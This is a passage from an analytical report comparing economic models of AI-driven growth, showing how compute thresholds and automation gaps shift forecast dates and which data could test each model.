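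Part of AI's current contribution to growth comes from building data centres and making chips, which raises output whether or not the finished systems replace any labour. The IMF, as quoted by Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), says it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will lead to faster productivity growth. Growth data from these two years may therefore overstate how much firms have automated.

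The data rule out assuming together that AI's abilities spread through the economy at 8% or more of the remaining tasks each year, that firms adopt AI immediately, and that digital workers are abundant. Either automation function could still describe what AI can do, since firms might use only a quarter of the new abilities. The data also provide no evidence about an upper limit on complexity that AI will reach in 2050.

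On the common path, the encodings with a threshold imply no AI-driven growth before 2029, so low growth before then is not evidence against them. If growth in 2027 is close to the IMF's forecast of 3.4%, rather than the 23% in GATE's default simulation, that will be evidence against the simulated planner's spending, but it will be little evidence for or against the automation function.

### A lower threshold, with an absolute or a relative gap

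Estimates of the AGI requirement have changed by several orders of magnitude since Davidson published his model. When a modeller lowers the requirement, the date of AGI moves by the same amount however the gap is defined, but how far the date of faster growth moves depends on that definition.

Take GATE's default requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ eFLOP and lower it to 10³³, the bottom of the model's range. If the gap is absolute, it stays at 5.9 OOMs, and the onset of automation comes 3.5 OOMs earlier, just like AGI. With GATE's relative gap, the position of the onset is

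$$\log_{10}C_{\text{onset}}=\log_{10}C_0+(1-\varphi)\,(\log_{10}T-\log_{10}C_0)$$

where *C*₀ is the compute of the starting run, *T* is the AGI requirement and φ is the relative gap, 0.55. Lowering the requirement by 3.5 OOMs therefore moves the onset by only 0.45 × 3.5, or about 1.6 OOMs. The gap itself shrinks from 5.9 to 4.0 OOMs.

| Result on the common path | Requirement 10³⁶·⁵ | Requirement 10³³, absolute gap | Requirement 10³³, relative gap |
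|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the onset | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁷·¹ | 10²⁹·⁰ |
| Onset of automation | 2029.9 | 2026.4 | 2028.3 |
| Half automation | 2032.5 | 2029.0 | 2030.1 |
| Full automation | 2035.8 | 2032.3 | 2032.3 |
| Output growth at the onset | 28% | 28% | 41% |

Both versions of the lower requirement put AGI in 2032.3, but automation begins almost two years later with the relative gap. AI then has to take over the same tasks in less time, so growth starts later and is faster once it starts.

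In the absolute version, automation rises from about May 2026, and growth is 28% a year if adoption is immediate. The third-quarter figures show no such jump, but a delay of a few months is only weak evidence against this version. If productivity were still growing by 2% in 2028, defending it would require assuming either slow adoption or a serious shortage of digital workers.

A relative gap prevents the model's starting share from contradicting the AGI requirement, because the onset always lies in the future as long as the requirement is above the starting run and φ is less than 1. Davidson rejected draws that implied too much automation in 2023, which has a similar effect because both methods make small gaps more likely when the requirement is low.

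Because the gap is relative, updating the model's starting point can delay the forecast even when AI progress is on track. Suppose a modeller restarts GATE in January 2027 with a largest run of 10²⁷·⁷ eFLOP, exactly as the common path predicted, and changes nothing else. The distance to 10³⁶·⁵ is now 8.8 OOMs, so the gap shrinks from 5.9 OOMs to 4.8, and the onset moves from 10³⁰·⁶ to 10³¹·⁷. Faster growth starts 1.1 years later, although no task has become harder for AI. To keep the original forecast, the modeller would have to raise φ from 0.55 to about 0.67.

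An absolute gap seems better for a model that people will keep updating, because it describes how tasks differ in difficulty, which does not depend on the year the simulation starts. The modeller then has to check each combination of requirement and gap against what AI can already do, which is extra work but uses evidence that a relative gap leaves out.

### Which measurements could correct the models

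Growth data may show little before 2029, so earlier corrections have to come from measuring what AI can do. At the start of 2027, the automated share on the common path is zero with Davidson's function, 10% with GATE's, 24% with the share that approaches 1 and 27% with the upper limit. A measurement accurate to within a few percentage points could distinguish most of these. Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026 cannot yet be used this way, because it counts tasks AI helps with as well as tasks it can take over. GATE's 10% also includes work done by older computers.

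Tadepalli infers the fall in the human share from METR's time horizons, which requires no list of tasks. But the method's tail index comes from software and research tasks and cannot apply to the whole economy. In Tadepalli's baseline, the human share would shrink by more than 90% a year, and the growth link would raise the ceiling on output about 65-fold in one year.

If AI's horizon doubles every 131 days and automation accounts for all of the world's 3.5% growth, each doubling can have removed less than 1% of the work people actually do, compared with 60% in Tadepalli's baseline for AI research. The difference could come from slow adoption, physical work, or a much larger amount of long and poorly defined work outside software. To separate these causes, researchers would need to find out how working hours in ordinary occupations divide among tasks of different lengths, and then measure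 AI's horizon on those tasks.

Companies may have better records of their own work. Favaro and Wright, whose work Tadepalli describes, divided Anthropic's research and development on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals. Ratings for individual tasks, repeated over several years, would show whether the remaining human work, at least in AI research, is shrinking at a steady rate or is on course to reach zero by a definite date.

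Financial markets could supply another early test, because investors who expect rapid growth should act before it arrives. The current version of *GATE* cannot be tested this way, since it has a planner instead of markets and produces no wages or interest rates. Epoch's researchers propose a market version partly because forward-looking prices would let people check the model sooner. This would compare the model with investors' expectations, which may differ from what AI will do.

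The final table shows how each model treats AGI and which evidence would most help correct its date for faster growth. An AGI date is an input if the modeller chooses it or starts from the milestone, and an output if the model calculates it.

| Model | What stands for AGI, or for the model's own milestone | Its date | What sets the date of acceleration | Data that could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
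| Cotra | Training compute for transformative AI | Output | The same threshold | Economic value of systems below the threshold |
| Davidson | Training compute for all cognitive tasks | Output | The requirement, the gap and a surge of investment | Automated share at two known levels of compute |
| *GATE* | Training compute for all tasks | Output | The requirement, the relative gap and the planner's spending | Actual AI investment and the automated share |
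| Korinek and Suh, bounded case | The most complex human task | Input: 5 or 20 years | The pace of automation from the first day | The human share of tasks over a decade or more |
| Jones and Tonetti, baseline | None; the share approaches 1 | None | How fast machines improve and take over tasks | Records of automation task by task |
| Acemoglu | None; AI affects 4.6% of work | None | No lasting acceleration | Adoption rates and cost savings in firms |
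| Restrepo | A finite compute cost for every task | Input, left open | When compute outweighs human labour | Compute needed to match a worker on each task |
| Epoch AI, remote work | AI that can do all remote work | Input | Number of digital workers and how well remote work replaces other work | Output of firms that gain abundant remote labour |
| AI Futures Project | The automated coder | Output | Not modelled for world output | Controlled trials of AI's effect on coding speed |
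| Tadepalli | None; the human share of AI research approaches zero | None | For AI progress only: whether both returns exceed 1 | Efficiency gains in the most advanced models |
| Davidson and colleagues | Full automation of software research | Input | Combined feedback from research and output | Effects of progress in one research field on others |
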